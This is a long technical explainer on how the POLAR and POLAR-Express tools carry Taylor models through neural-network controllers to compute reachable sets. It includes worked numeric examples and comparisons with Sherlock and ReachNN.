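# How POLAR and POLAR-Express propagate Taylor models through neural networks

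## Neural-network controllers, reachable sets and Taylor models

POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express are software tools for verifying neural-network controlled systems, in which a neural network sets the control input of a physical system, such as a vehicle or a spacecraft, at regular intervals. Given a set of possible starting states, the tools compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within a fixed time. An engineer can then check whether that region avoids all unsafe states, or ends inside a target. The guarantee is for the mathematical model of the system, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

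*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of the two tools in a June 2021 preprint and appeared at a verification symposium in 2022. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor in March 2023, and the journal version appeared in March 2024. The nine POLAR-Express authors include all five from POLAR.

### The control loop

The physical part of the system is the plant. A differential equation describes its motion:

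x′ = f(x, u)

Here x is the list of state variables (positions and velocities, say), u is the list of control inputs (thrust, steering angle), and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller is a feed-forward neural network κ, a function that passes numbers through a sequence of layers and keeps no memory between calls. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, the network receives the current state and outputs a control input, which then stays constant until the next call. The period δ is the control step. During the step that begins at time iδ, the plant therefore follows

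x′(t) = f(x(t), u_i), with u_i = κ(x(iδ)).

In practice, a controller usually does some arithmetic before and after the network, and the model that Wang and colleagues use allows for this. One of their examples is a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. Its state consists of two position coordinates, two velocity components and a speed limit. The limit is 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance to the origin, so it tightens as the craft approaches. A preprocessing stage divides the positions by 1,000, doubles the velocities and includes the current speed as an extra input. A postprocessing stage applies the tanh function to the network's two outputs, which keeps the thrust in each direction between −1 and 1.

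The function f must be locally Lipschitz continuous, which means roughly that it has no infinitely steep places. Each starting state then leads to exactly one trajectory. Without noise, the state at time t is a function Φ(x₀, t), called the flowmap, that depends only on the starting state x₀ and the time. The flowmap rarely has a closed form, even when every part of the loop is known exactly, and most of the work in POLAR goes into enclosing it.

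Nobody knows the starting state of a real system exactly, so the analysis begins from an initial set, a box with one interval per state variable. The bounded-time reachability problem is to determine whether any trajectory from that box enters an unsafe set within K control steps, or whether all trajectories end in a target set after K steps. For the spacecraft, a state is unsafe if the speed exceeds the limit. A much smaller benchmark, which has a target set, has two state variables, with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁, and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The initial set is x₁ in [0.8, 0.9] and x₂ in [0.5, 0.6], and the system should reach x₁ in [0, 0.2] and x₂ in [0.05, 0.3] after 35 control steps.

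Simulation cannot settle either question. A simulator follows one starting state at a time, and a box contains infinitely many of them.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

No algorithm can answer the reachability question for every neural-network controlled system when the number of steps is unlimited. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proved this with two-counter machines. A two-counter machine is a numbered list of instructions acting on two non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Even for programs this simple, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the program halts.

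The proof builds a neural network that takes three numbers, the current line and the two counters, and outputs their values after one instruction. Its hidden neurons use only the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The plant only copies the network's output into the state, so calling the network repeatedly runs the program, and the system reaches the target "current line = last line" exactly when the program halts. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough, so the hardness does not come from complicated physics or uncertainty about the start.

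However, POLAR and POLAR-Express fix the number of steps K in advance, and the proof does not cover that case. For a ReLU network with a plant as simple as the one in the proof, an exact answer for K steps can in principle be computed, because a ReLU network turns a region with flat faces into a finite collection of such regions. But as Schilling and Zimmermann recount, Katz and colleagues showed that the question is NP-complete even for a single pass through the network, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. The theory is less settled for smooth activation functions built from exponentials. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed that reachability for the network alone is decidable with one hidden layer, but their result for deeper networks depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory.

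A realistic plant then adds a nonlinear differential equation with no closed-form solution. Wang and colleagues justify approximation by citing undecidability, which is a fair general reason. For the bounded question their tool answers, the stronger reasons seem to be the lack of a closed-form solution and the amount of computation an exact answer would take.

A verifier can instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because those states may or may not be reachable.

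If the target set contains the whole over-approximation at the final time, every trajectory reaches the target and the tool returns "Yes". If the two sets do not intersect, every trajectory misses and it returns "No". If they overlap only in part, it returns "Unknown". An "Unknown" can result from a loose over-approximation as well as from the controller's behavior, so a tighter method may turn it into a "Yes" without any change to the system. A loose over-approximation is still correct but may prove nothing (the set of all conceivable states is an extreme example). Researchers therefore compete on tightness as well as speed.

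Most tools build the over-approximation one control step at a time. They enclose the network's possible outputs for the current set of states, then enclose the plant's motion during the step in a chain of sets called flowpipes. The set at the end of the step becomes the starting set for the next. Any over-approximation error therefore carries into the next network call, where it can grow. How fast it grows depends heavily on the type of enclosure the tool uses.

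### Intervals and Taylor models

The simplest enclosure is an interval. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d], and x·y lies between the smallest and largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd. A program can bound a long calculation with certainty by applying such rules to each operation in turn.

The bounds are often loose because an interval doesn't record how its values depend on the original variables. For x in [−1, 1], x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. Makino and Berz attribute most of the overestimation in interval arithmetic to this loss of functional dependency in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*.

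A Taylor model keeps most of the dependency. It is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial in some variables x ranging over a box D, and I is an interval, the remainder. The pair encloses a function f if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

On [−1, 1], the values of eˣ lie in the interval [0.367, 2.719]. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 with remainder [−0.133, 0.219] is a Taylor model of the same function. At each x, it bounds the value to within an interval 0.352 wide, about a seventh of the width of the first interval. Adding the cubic term x³/6 shrinks the remainder to [0, 0.052]. The order of a Taylor model is the highest degree its polynomial may have.

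The physicists Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models in the 1990s to solve differential equations with guaranteed error bounds. In *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, Makino and Berz write that the methods originated in beam physics. They define p as the Taylor polynomial of f, so f must have enough derivatives for that polynomial to exist. Wang and colleagues relax this definition to allow any polynomial, provided the remainder covers the difference between it and f, but they keep the name "Taylor model". The relaxation matters for neural networks because ReLU has a kink at zero and therefore has no Taylor expansion there.

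To calculate with Taylor models one needs rules for combining them. Suppose (p_f, I_f) encloses f and (p_g, I_g) encloses g over the same box. For the sum, the polynomials add and the remainders add:

(p_f + p_g, I_f + I_g).

The product takes more care. Write f = p_f + a and g = p_g + b, where a is some number in I_f and b some number in I_g. Multiplying out gives

f·g = p_f·p_g + a·p_g + p_f·b + a·b.

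Only the first term is a known polynomial, and its degree may exceed the order k. Split it into the part of degree at most k, which stays, and the rest r_k, which has to go. Let B(q) stand for any interval that contains all values of a polynomial q over the box. Everything except the retained polynomial then moves into the remainder, so in the arithmetic that Huang and colleagues use the product is

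(p_f·p_g − r_k, I_f·B(p_g) + B(p_f)·I_g + I_f·I_g + B(r_k)).

For example, let x range over [−1, 1] and let the order be 1, so the polynomial keeps only constant and linear terms. Let p_f = 1 + 0.5x with I_f = [−0.1, 0.1], and p_g = 2 + x with I_g = [−0.2, 0.2]. The product of the polynomials is 2 + 2x + 0.5x². The first two terms stay in the polynomial, and r₁ = 0.5x² moves into the remainder. Over [−1, 1], B(p_f) = [0.5, 1.5] and B(p_g) = [1, 3].

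| Part of the remainder | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I_f·B(p_g) | [−0.1, 0.1]·[1, 3] | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| B(p_f)·I_g | [0.5, 1.5]·[−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| I_f·I_g | [−0.1, 0.1]·[−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| B(r₁) | range of 0.5x² | [0, 0.5] |
| Total | sum of the four | [−0.62, 1.12] |

The product is therefore 2 + 2x with remainder [−0.62, 1.12]. At x = 1 the true product lies between 1.4·2.8 = 3.92 and 1.6·3.2 = 5.12, and the Taylor model gives [3.38, 5.12], which contains that range.

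With order 2, the quadratic term would have stayed in the polynomial and the remainder would have been [−0.62, 0.62]. A higher order makes the remainder smaller but adds terms to store and multiply, and the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables. The remainder also depends on the choice of B. If B bounds x² by multiplying [−1, 1] by itself, it gets [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. At order 1, B(r₁) would then be [−0.5, 0.5] and the total remainder would be [−1.12, 1.12].

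Some slack also remains at every order, because the remainder is a single interval that must cover the worst x in the box. At x = −1, the true product lies in [0.32, 0.72], which has width 0.4, but the order-2 model allows a width of 1.24.

### Range and functional over-approximation

A range over-approximation encloses the set of values a function takes. A functional over-approximation, such as a Taylor model, bounds the value separately at each input. In a control loop the difference is large because the controller computes its output from the plant's state, so the two are not independent.

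Suppose a single state x lies in [−1, 1], the network's output u is always within 0.1 of −x, and one control step replaces x by x + 0.5u. The controller pushes the state back towards zero. As a Taylor model the output is u = −x + [−0.1, 0.1], and substituting it gives

x + 0.5u = x − 0.5x + [−0.05, 0.05] = 0.5x + [−0.05, 0.05],

so the new state lies in [−0.55, 0.55]. The cancellation between x and −0.5x happens inside the polynomial.

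If the analysis keeps only the range of u, which is [−1.1, 1.1], then adding half of that range to [−1, 1] gives [−1.55, 1.55]. This set is almost three times as wide as the previous result, and wider than the initial set. It covers the case where x = 1 and u = 1.1, a push in the wrong direction that this controller never makes. The controller is stabilising, but the wider set makes it look as though it might not be.

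The gap widens when the loop repeats. The table below gives the half-width of the interval around zero after repeated applications of the same update. The second column is for the smallest interval valid for a controller within 0.1 of −x. The third column uses the Taylor-model rules above, with x always meaning the starting state, and the last uses only ranges.

| Control steps | Smallest valid interval | Taylor model | Ranges only |
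|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.3625 | 3.6125 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.691 | 8.253 |

The Taylor model gives much tighter bounds than the ranges, but its interval starts to grow again after three steps. The polynomial part halves at every step, while the remainder grows. After the first step the remainder is [−0.05, 0.05]. In the second step, that uncertainty enters once through the state and once, with the opposite sign, through the control input, so half of it should cancel. Because the remainder is a plain interval, the arithmetic adds the two contributions instead, and the new half-width is 0.05 + 0.5·(0.05 + 0.1) = 0.125, where 0.075 would have been enough. The half-width grows by the same rule as in the range analysis, multiplying by 1.5 and adding 0.05 at each step, but it starts from 0 rather than 1.

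A Taylor model therefore postpones the loss of dependency, and smaller remainders postpone it for longer. The problem is worse with several state variables because of the wrapping effect, the growth of boxes under repeated linear maps.

Wang and colleagues classify the existing tools this way. They count NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO as range methods, along with a baseline they built from the network verifier α,β-CROWN and the differential-equation tool Flow*. They count Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express as functional methods. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since CORA also uses polynomials, representing sets as polynomial zonotopes. It is classed as a range method because its polynomials use different variables from the flowmap's.

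With a range method, a developer can join an existing network verifier to an existing differential-equation solver and inherit the correctness of both. The combination often works well on simple problems, but Wang and colleagues expect it to perform poorly when the plant is strongly nonlinear or the initial set is large. Functional methods tend to give tighter flowpipes in those cases, though they have to multiply and compose polynomials in many variables, which takes a lot of computation.

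## Passing a Taylor model through one layer

At the start of each control step, POLAR has a Taylor model of every state variable and must compute one for every control input, both in terms of the starting state x₀. In the first control step, the network's input is x₀, with a remainder of zero. In later steps, the state is a longer polynomial in x₀, usually with a nonzero remainder.

A layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result. POLAR uses a rule for carrying a Taylor model through one layer and repeats it for each layer until it reaches the output.

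### The base algorithm

Wang and colleagues write the algorithm as a loop that runs once for each hidden layer and once for the output layer. Let (p, I) be the vector of Taylor models entering a layer, one for each incoming value. Each pass has four steps.

1. Compute the pre-activations as Taylor models: (q, J) = W·(p, I) + b.
2. For each neuron j, find an interval [α_j, β_j] that contains q_j(x₀) + J_j for every x₀ in the initial set.
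3. For each neuron, choose a polynomial s_j in a single variable z and a number ε_j, such that σ(z) is within ε_j of s_j(z) for every z in [α_j, β_j].
4. Substitute the Taylor model (q_j, J_j) for z in s_j, using the rules for sums and products. Move every term of degree above the order k into the remainder, and add [−ε_j, ε_j] to the remainder. The result is the Taylor model of the neuron's output.

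The vector of outputs then becomes (p, I) for the next layer. An output neuron without an activation function needs only step 1.

The approximation in step 3 is always one-dimensional because an activation function takes a single number. A degree-4 polynomial s_j has five coefficients whether the plant has two state variables or twelve. Polynomials in many variables enter the calculation only through q_j. Either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial can be used for s_j, and the choice can change the final remainder considerably.

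The resulting Taylor model is a valid enclosure of the layer's outputs. Suppose that, for a given starting state x₀, the true values entering the layer lie in p(x₀) + I. The true pre-activations then lie in q(x₀) + J, so each one is inside its interval [α_j, β_j], where s_j is accurate to within ε_j. The true outputs therefore lie in the new Taylor model evaluated at x₀. Repeating this argument for every layer shows that the final Taylor model, evaluated at any starting state, contains the control input that the network would compute for that starting state. *POLAR* combines this result with an induction over control steps to prove that the flowpipes contain every reachable state.

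Step 2 also affects accuracy, though indirectly. Suppose a pre-activation is q = x₀ − x₀² with x₀ in [−1, 1]. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−2, 1], but the true range is [−2, 0.25]. The polynomial s_j must then be accurate up to z = 1, although q never exceeds 0.25. The enclosure remains correct, but ε_j is larger than necessary and can grow quickly as the interval widens. For the cubic approximation of tanh used below, doubling a small interval around zero multiplies the error by about 32.

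The neurons in a layer do not use each other's outputs, so POLAR-Express processes them in parallel on several threads.

### In what sense the affine step is exact

Step 1 is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. It introduces no error into the polynomials. Each entry of Wp + b is a weighted sum of the old polynomials plus a number, so its degree is no higher than theirs and nothing needs to be truncated.

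For the remainder, suppose that the error e_k in the k-th incoming value can lie anywhere in [−r_k, r_k]. The error in the pre-activation of neuron j is then the sum of W_jk·e_k over all k. It is largest when every e_k is at the end of its interval that matches the sign of W_jk, which gives

|W_j1|·r₁ + |W_j2|·r₂ + … .

Interval arithmetic returns exactly this half-width. The errors can reach it, so no smaller interval would be valid for that neuron. The affine step is therefore exact for the remainder too, when each neuron is considered separately.

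Interval arithmetic loses the relation between neurons. The errors that push one neuron to its limit generally do not do the same to the next. The set of possible error vectors, W·I, is usually a slanted shape, and interval arithmetic replaces it with the smallest box around it. Wang and colleagues describe such linear maps as a main source of overestimation in interval arithmetic.

The loss can be large where a network widens. If two inputs feed 20 neurons, W·I is at most a two-dimensional parallelogram in a 20-dimensional space, but in the box around it, all 20 errors can vary independently. The box adds no extra points only when each uncertain input feeds at most one neuron, which is not the case in controllers with fully connected layers.

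### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows how much each step contributes. Let the order be 3, and let the network have one input y, with the Taylor model 0.2x₀ ± 0.01 for x₀ in [−1, 1]. Here ±0.01 stands for the remainder [−0.01, 0.01]. The input goes to two tanh neurons with weights 1 and 0.5 and no biases, and the output is the first neuron minus the second:

u = tanh(y) − tanh(0.5y).

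Multiplying by the weights gives pre-activations of 0.2x₀ ± 0.01 and 0.1x₀ ± 0.005. Their ranges are [−0.21, 0.21] and [−0.105, 0.105].

Both neurons can use the polynomial z − z³/3, the start of the Taylor series of tanh. Its error is never more than 2|z|⁵/15. At the ends of the two ranges this bound is 0.0000545 and 0.0000017, so these are the values of ε for the first and second neurons.

The next step is the substitution, which for the first neuron starts with squaring z = 0.2x₀ ± 0.01. The polynomial part of the square is 0.04x₀². The remainder comes from two cross terms and the square of ±0.01. Each cross term is the product of ±0.01 and the polynomial's range, ±0.2, so it contributes 0.002. The square contributes 0.0001, so z² = 0.04x₀² ± 0.0041.

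Multiplying by 0.2x₀ ± 0.01 once more gives 0.008x₀³, and the new remainder has three parts:

0.0041·0.2 + 0.04·0.01 + 0.0041·0.01 = 0.00082 + 0.0004 + 0.000041 = 0.001261.

As a check, this equals 0.21³ − 0.2³, the most that an error of 0.01 can add to the cube of 0.2. The calculation for the second neuron is the same, except that its starting values are half as large.

| Quantity | First neuron | Second neuron |
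|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation z | 0.2x₀ ± 0.01 | 0.1x₀ ± 0.005 |
| z² | 0.04x₀² ± 0.0041 | 0.01x₀² ± 0.001025 |
| z³ | 0.008x₀³ ± 0.001261 | 0.001x₀³ ± 0.000158 |
| z³/3 | 0.002667x₀³ ± 0.000420 | 0.000333x₀³ ± 0.000053 |
| Approximation error ε | 0.000054 | 0.000002 |
| Neuron's output | 0.2x₀ − 0.002667x₀³ ± 0.010475 | 0.1x₀ − 0.000333x₀³ ± 0.005054 |

No term has degree above 3, so there is nothing to truncate. The output layer is another affine step, with weights 1 and −1. The polynomials subtract, but the half-widths of the remainders add:

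u = 0.1x₀ − 0.0023x₀³ ± 0.0155.

At x₀ = 1, this places the output in [0.082, 0.113]. The network's true outputs for inputs between 0.19 and 0.21 run from 0.093 to 0.102, so the enclosure is correct but about three times as wide as the true range. Over the whole initial set, the true output stays within ±0.102 and the Taylor model gives ±0.113. An analysis that keeps only ranges would subtract the separate ranges of the two neurons and give ±0.312.

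The remainder of 0.0155 breaks down as follows.

| Source of error | Contribution to the half-width |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty already in the input, which really does reach the output | 0.0050 |
| Boxing the errors of the two neurons separately | 0.0100 |
| Products with the remainder when computing z³ | 0.0005 |
| Approximating tanh by a cubic | 0.0001 |
| Truncation at order 3 | 0 |

Nearly two thirds of the remainder comes from boxing. An input error e changes the first pre-activation by e and the second by 0.5e, so the possible error pairs lie on a line segment from (−0.01, −0.005) to (0.01, 0.005). The box around that segment also has corners at (0.01, −0.005) and (−0.01, 0.005), which cannot occur. The output layer subtracts the second error from the first, and the difference is ±0.015 at these corners but stays within ±0.005 on the segment.

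The products in step 4 also lose some dependency. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so an input error of 0.01 can change the first neuron's output by at most 0.01. The arithmetic gives 0.01042 before adding ε, because it treats the errors in z and z³ as unrelated.

Even a perfect approximation of tanh would reduce the remainder here only from 0.01553 to about 0.01547, because the pre-activation ranges are narrow. If the first pre-activation ranged over [−1.01, 1.01], the same cubic would differ from tanh by up to 0.099, ten times the input remainder, and the choice of polynomial would matter a lot.

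Truncation can also become significant. At order 2, the two neurons' cubic terms move into their remainders, and the result is 0.1x₀ ± 0.0185. Keeping order 3 does not avoid truncation in a deeper network, because substituting one cubic into another gives degree 9, and the terms above degree 3 must move into the remainder at every layer.

*POLAR* includes a slightly larger example, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and sigmoid activations throughout. The input remainders are large, up to ±0.2. At order 2, the base algorithm returns a constant of 0.792, a few terms in the starting state x₀ that together change the output by at most 0.016, and a remainder of ±0.132, about eight times that change. Some of the remainder's width reflects real uncertainty in the input, but the example shows how a Taylor model can give little more information than an interval after only three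 layers, which is why POLAR adds a symbolic treatment of the remainders.

### Approximating the whole network at once

The loss from boxing arises because the algorithm encloses the neurons separately and combines them afterwards. One can instead approximate the whole network by a single polynomial in its inputs. For the two-neuron network, that polynomial is

u ≈ 0.5y − 0.2917y³,

with an error of at most 0.00006 for y in [−0.21, 0.21]. Substituting 0.2x₀ ± 0.01 for y gives the same polynomial in x₀ as before, but with a remainder of only ±0.0054. The subtraction is already inside the coefficient 0.5, so the input error enters the linear term once and the two contributions have no chance to add up.

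An approximation of the whole network can therefore be much tighter than the base algorithm's. But it is hard to find a good polynomial for a trained network with many neurons, and to prove a bound on its error that holds for every input.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) solved this problem by extending Sherlock, a tool that computes output ranges of ReLU networks. At each control step, the method samples inputs from the current set of states, runs the network on them, and fits a polynomial to the results by least squares. It fits a linear function first, then a quadratic one to the remaining error, and so on until the largest remaining error at the samples is small enough. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the later error calculation manageable.

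The fit does not bound the error between the samples, so a second stage has to. Finding the largest gap between a network and a polynomial directly is too hard for current solvers, even when the network is tiny. Dutta and colleagues therefore replace the polynomial with a piecewise linear function that stays within a chosen tolerance of it. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so finding the largest gap between them is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The tolerance plus this gap gives the remainder.

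One of the test systems, a mechanical oscillator with a rotating mass, has four state variables and a controller with 300 neurons. Over a box of states 0.1 wide in each direction, the method encloses the controller's output in a quadratic polynomial with 15 coefficients plus a remainder of ±0.018. Every quadratic coefficient is below 0.001, so the network is almost linear over that box. The polynomial varies by about 0.43 across the box, which is about 12 times the full width of the remainder.

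Tests on the same system give direct evidence that functional over-approximation helps. With a smaller initial box, 0.01 wide in each direction, Dutta and colleagues also tried passing only Sherlock's output ranges to the differential-equation tool Flow*. The over-approximation became too large to continue after two control steps, while the version with polynomials continued beyond 20 steps. Both versions use Sherlock for the network and Flow* for the plant, so the polynomials probably explain the difference. Passing only ranges failed on all of their benchmarks.

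Sherlock's method depends on the network being piecewise linear, although its developers note that piecewise linear approximations could extend it to other activations. *ReachNN* (2019) introduced a more general approach that needs only a Lipschitz constant for the network, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The tool encloses the current states in a box and builds a Bernstein polynomial from the network's values on a regular grid in that box. If the inputs are rescaled to numbers t₁, …, tₙ between 0 and 1, and κ is the network, a polynomial of degree d in each input is

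B(t) = Σ κ(k₁/d, …, kₙ/d) · b_k₁(t₁) · … · b_kₙ(tₙ),

where b_k(t) = C(d, k)·tᵏ·(1 − t)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, C(d, k) is a binomial coefficient, and the sum covers every combination of whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ from 0 to d. There are d + 1 choices for each of the n inputs. The tool must therefore run the network at (d + 1)ⁿ points, and must do so again at every control step, because the box changes.

| Network inputs n | Grid points at degree 4 (5ⁿ) | Possible terms in an order-4 Taylor model |
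|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 625 | 70 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 210 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 1,820 |

The numbers in the last column are for one Taylor-model variable per input. They grow much more slowly because the order limits the total degree of a term, while the Bernstein grid allows degree 4 in every input at once. With 12 inputs, running a small network 244 million times may be feasible on modern hardware, but the tool also has to substitute the Taylor models of the state into a polynomial with up to 244 million coefficients. Lowering the degree to 2 still leaves 3¹², or 531,441, grid points. The size of these polynomials grows exponentially with the number of inputs but, for a fixed number of inputs, only polynomially with the degree, although *POLAR* describes it as exponential in the degree.

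The error bound also requires sampling. One can divide the box into small cells, measure the gap between the network and the polynomial at the centre of each cell, and use the Lipschitz constant to bound how much the gap can grow towards the cell's edges. Halving the cell width halves this allowance for growth but requires 2ⁿ times as many samples. For a box 0.1 wide in each direction, a network with L = 1 and an allowance of 0.01, the method needs roughly 10 cells per direction, or 100 samples for two inputs and a million for six.

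The successor tool, ReachNN* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2020), runs this sampling on a graphics processor, which can evaluate many samples simultaneously. It ran 7 to 422 times faster than ReachNN on the paper's benchmarks, which all have two to four state variables. But the number of samples still grows just as fast with the number of inputs. Even with only five samples per direction, four additional inputs would multiply the number of samples by 625, more than the largest measured speed-up.

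Overestimating the Lipschitz constant also loosens the error bound, which is proportional to it. ReachNN* computes the constant layer by layer. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices. For the two-neuron network above, this gives 1.58, although the network's slope never exceeds 0.5. Like the boxing step, this method doesn't account for the cancellation between the two neurons.

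When the error is too large, Fan and colleagues propose retraining the controller to imitate the original with a smaller Lipschitz constant. They tested this on the two-variable benchmark with x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁, adding a region that the system must avoid. Verification returned "Unknown" for the original controller but succeeded for a retrained one. The proof applies only to the retrained controller, so an engineer would have to use that controller instead of the original.

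POLAR approximates each neuron's activation function with a Bernstein polynomial as it propagates through the layers, so its grids are one-dimensional. One of its test systems, a rotating rigid body, has six state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. At degree 4, approximating all 192 hidden neurons takes 960 evaluations of a function of one number. ReachNN's grid over the network's six inputs would take 15,625 runs of the entire network. Both methods need further samples to check the error, which POLAR takes along one interval per neuron and ReachNN would have to take throughout a six-dimensional box.

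Wang and colleagues go further and write that end-to-end methods cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions, because they sample the input space. This is fair for Bernstein grids but seems too strong for Sherlock, since regression can use any set of samples and a quadratic polynomial in 17 variables has only 171 coefficients. The piecewise linear stage could still need very many pieces, so Dutta and colleagues split the polynomial into a sum of parts with two or three variables each and treat the parts separately. They computed flowpipes for a quadrotor with 17 state variables over 10 time units, starting from a small initial set with nine variables in intervals 0.01 wide and the other eight fixed. They write that large initial sets limit their method, because a low-degree polynomial then fits the network poorly and a high-degree one takes a lot of computation. They also report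 that overestimation may grow out of control when trajectories move apart before converging.

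## Approximating smooth activation functions

The base algorithm leaves open how to choose each neuron's polynomial and its error bound ε on the pre-activation range [α, β]. The most common smooth activation functions are

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid and tanh both have S-shaped graphs, steepest at zero and nearly flat far from it. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, and tanh from −1 to 1. They are the same curve, shifted and rescaled, because sigmoid(z) = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2). An approximation of tanh on [−2, 2] with an error of 0.2 therefore gives an approximation of the sigmoid on [−4, 4] with an error of 0.1, so most of the examples below use only tanh.

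POLAR can use either a Taylor polynomial, built from the function's derivatives at a single point, or a Bernstein polynomial, built from the function's values at several points across the range.

### Taylor expansion at the centre of the range

Let c = (α + β)/2 be the centre of the pre-activation range. The Taylor polynomial of order k for an activation function σ is

σ(c) + σ′(c)·(z − c) + σ″(c)·(z − c)²/2 + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)·(z − c)ᵏ/k!

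The derivatives take little work because they are polynomials in the function's own value. Writing T for tanh(c) and S for sigmoid(c), the first three are:

| Derivative | tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − T² | S(1 − S) |
| Second | −2T(1 − T²) | S(1 − S)(1 − 2S) |
| Third | −2(1 − T²)(1 − 3T²) | S(1 − S)(1 − 6S + 6S²) |

Suppose a tanh neuron has the pre-activation range [0, 2]. The centre is 1, where tanh is 0.762, and the order-3 polynomial is

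0.762 + 0.420(z − 1) − 0.320(z − 1)² + 0.104(z − 1)³.

At z = 2 this is within 0.002 of the true value. At z = 0 it gives −0.082 instead of 0, its largest error on the range.

To bound the error without checking every point, POLAR uses Lagrange's form of the remainder. For each z there is some point ξ between c and z at which the error is exactly

σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)·(z − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!

The exact value of ξ is unknown, but it lies in the pre-activation range, so bounding the derivative over that whole range is enough. For order 3, the relevant derivative is the fourth derivative of tanh, which is 8T(2 − 3T²)(1 − T²), where T now stands for tanh(ξ). Its absolute value never exceeds 4.09. On a range of half-width h, the error is therefore at most 4.09h⁴/24, or about 0.17h⁴, and halving the range divides this bound by 16.

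POLAR evaluates the formula in interval arithmetic, which can give a looser bound because T appears three times in the derivative. On [−2, 2], bounding the factors separately and multiplying the results gives 15.4 instead of 4.09.

A smooth activation function has derivatives of every order, and the Lagrange remainder bounds the error of its Taylor approximation. *ReachNN* argued against using Taylor models to enclose a whole network because ReLU networks are not differentiable and the approach lacked a theoretical error bound, but neither objection applies to a single smooth function.

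### Bernstein polynomials in one variable

A Bernstein polynomial needs only function values. Let w = β − α be the width of the range, and let t = (z − α)/w be the position of z within it, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. The Bernstein polynomial of order k is

p(z) = Σ σ(α + iw/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ · (1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum covers i = 0, 1, …, k. This is the one-variable case of the formula that ReachNN applies to an entire network.

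The factor C(k, i)·tⁱ·(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ is the probability of getting i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. These factors are never negative and add up to 1, so p(z) is a weighted average of the k + 1 function values, with more weight on the points near z. The polynomial therefore lies between the smallest and largest of these values, so it stays within the range of the function.

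For tanh on [−2, 2] with order 3, the four points are −2, −2/3, 2/3 and 2, and the values there are −0.964, −0.583, 0.583 and 0.964. The formula simplifies to

p(z) = 0.580z − 0.0245z³.

*POLAR* calls this "Bernstein interpolation" and says its advantage is that the polynomial equals the function at k + 1 points, whereas a Taylor polynomial is only guaranteed to equal it at one. The claim about Bernstein polynomials is wrong for orders above 1. A Bernstein polynomial uses the function's values at k + 1 points, but in general it equals the function only at the two ends, because averaging smooths out the values in between. In the example, p(2/3) is 0.379, while tanh(2/3) is 0.583. The mistake makes Bernstein polynomials sound more accurate than they are, but it does not affect the tool's correctness, because a separate calculation bounds the error.

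### Bounding the error from samples

Bernstein polynomials have no equivalent of the Lagrange remainder that POLAR could use for functions with kinks. *ReachNN* gives a general theoretical bound for functions with Lipschitz constant L. In one variable, the bound is Lw/(2√k), where w is the width of the interval and k is the order of the polynomial. For tanh, L is 1, so at order 3 the bound on [−2, 2] is 1.15, which is larger than any value tanh takes, while the true error is about 0.21.

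POLAR therefore uses ReachNN's sampling method along a single interval, which it divides into m equal segments. If e is the largest difference between p and σ at any of the m midpoints, and L·w/m is the allowance for growth between them, the bound is

ε = e + L·w/m.

The proof takes two steps. The first is to show that p has the same Lipschitz constant as σ. Write z₀, z₁, …, z_k for the k + 1 equally spaced points, which are w/k apart. Differentiating the Bernstein formula and collecting terms gives

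p′(z) = Σ [σ(z_{i+1}) − σ(z_i)]/(w/k) · C(k − 1, i) · tⁱ · (1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ,

with i now running from 0 to k − 1. Each fraction is the average slope of σ between two neighbouring points, which lies between −L and L. The remaining factors are again coin-toss probabilities, this time for k − 1 tosses, and add up to 1. The slope of p is therefore a weighted average of numbers between −L and L, and it lies between −L and L as well.

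The result is well known in approximation theory. Başcanbaz-Tunca, Erençin and İnce-İlarslan (2016), in *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma Operators on Simplex*, credit an elementary proof to Brown, Elliott and Paget and an earlier, probabilistic one to Lindvall.

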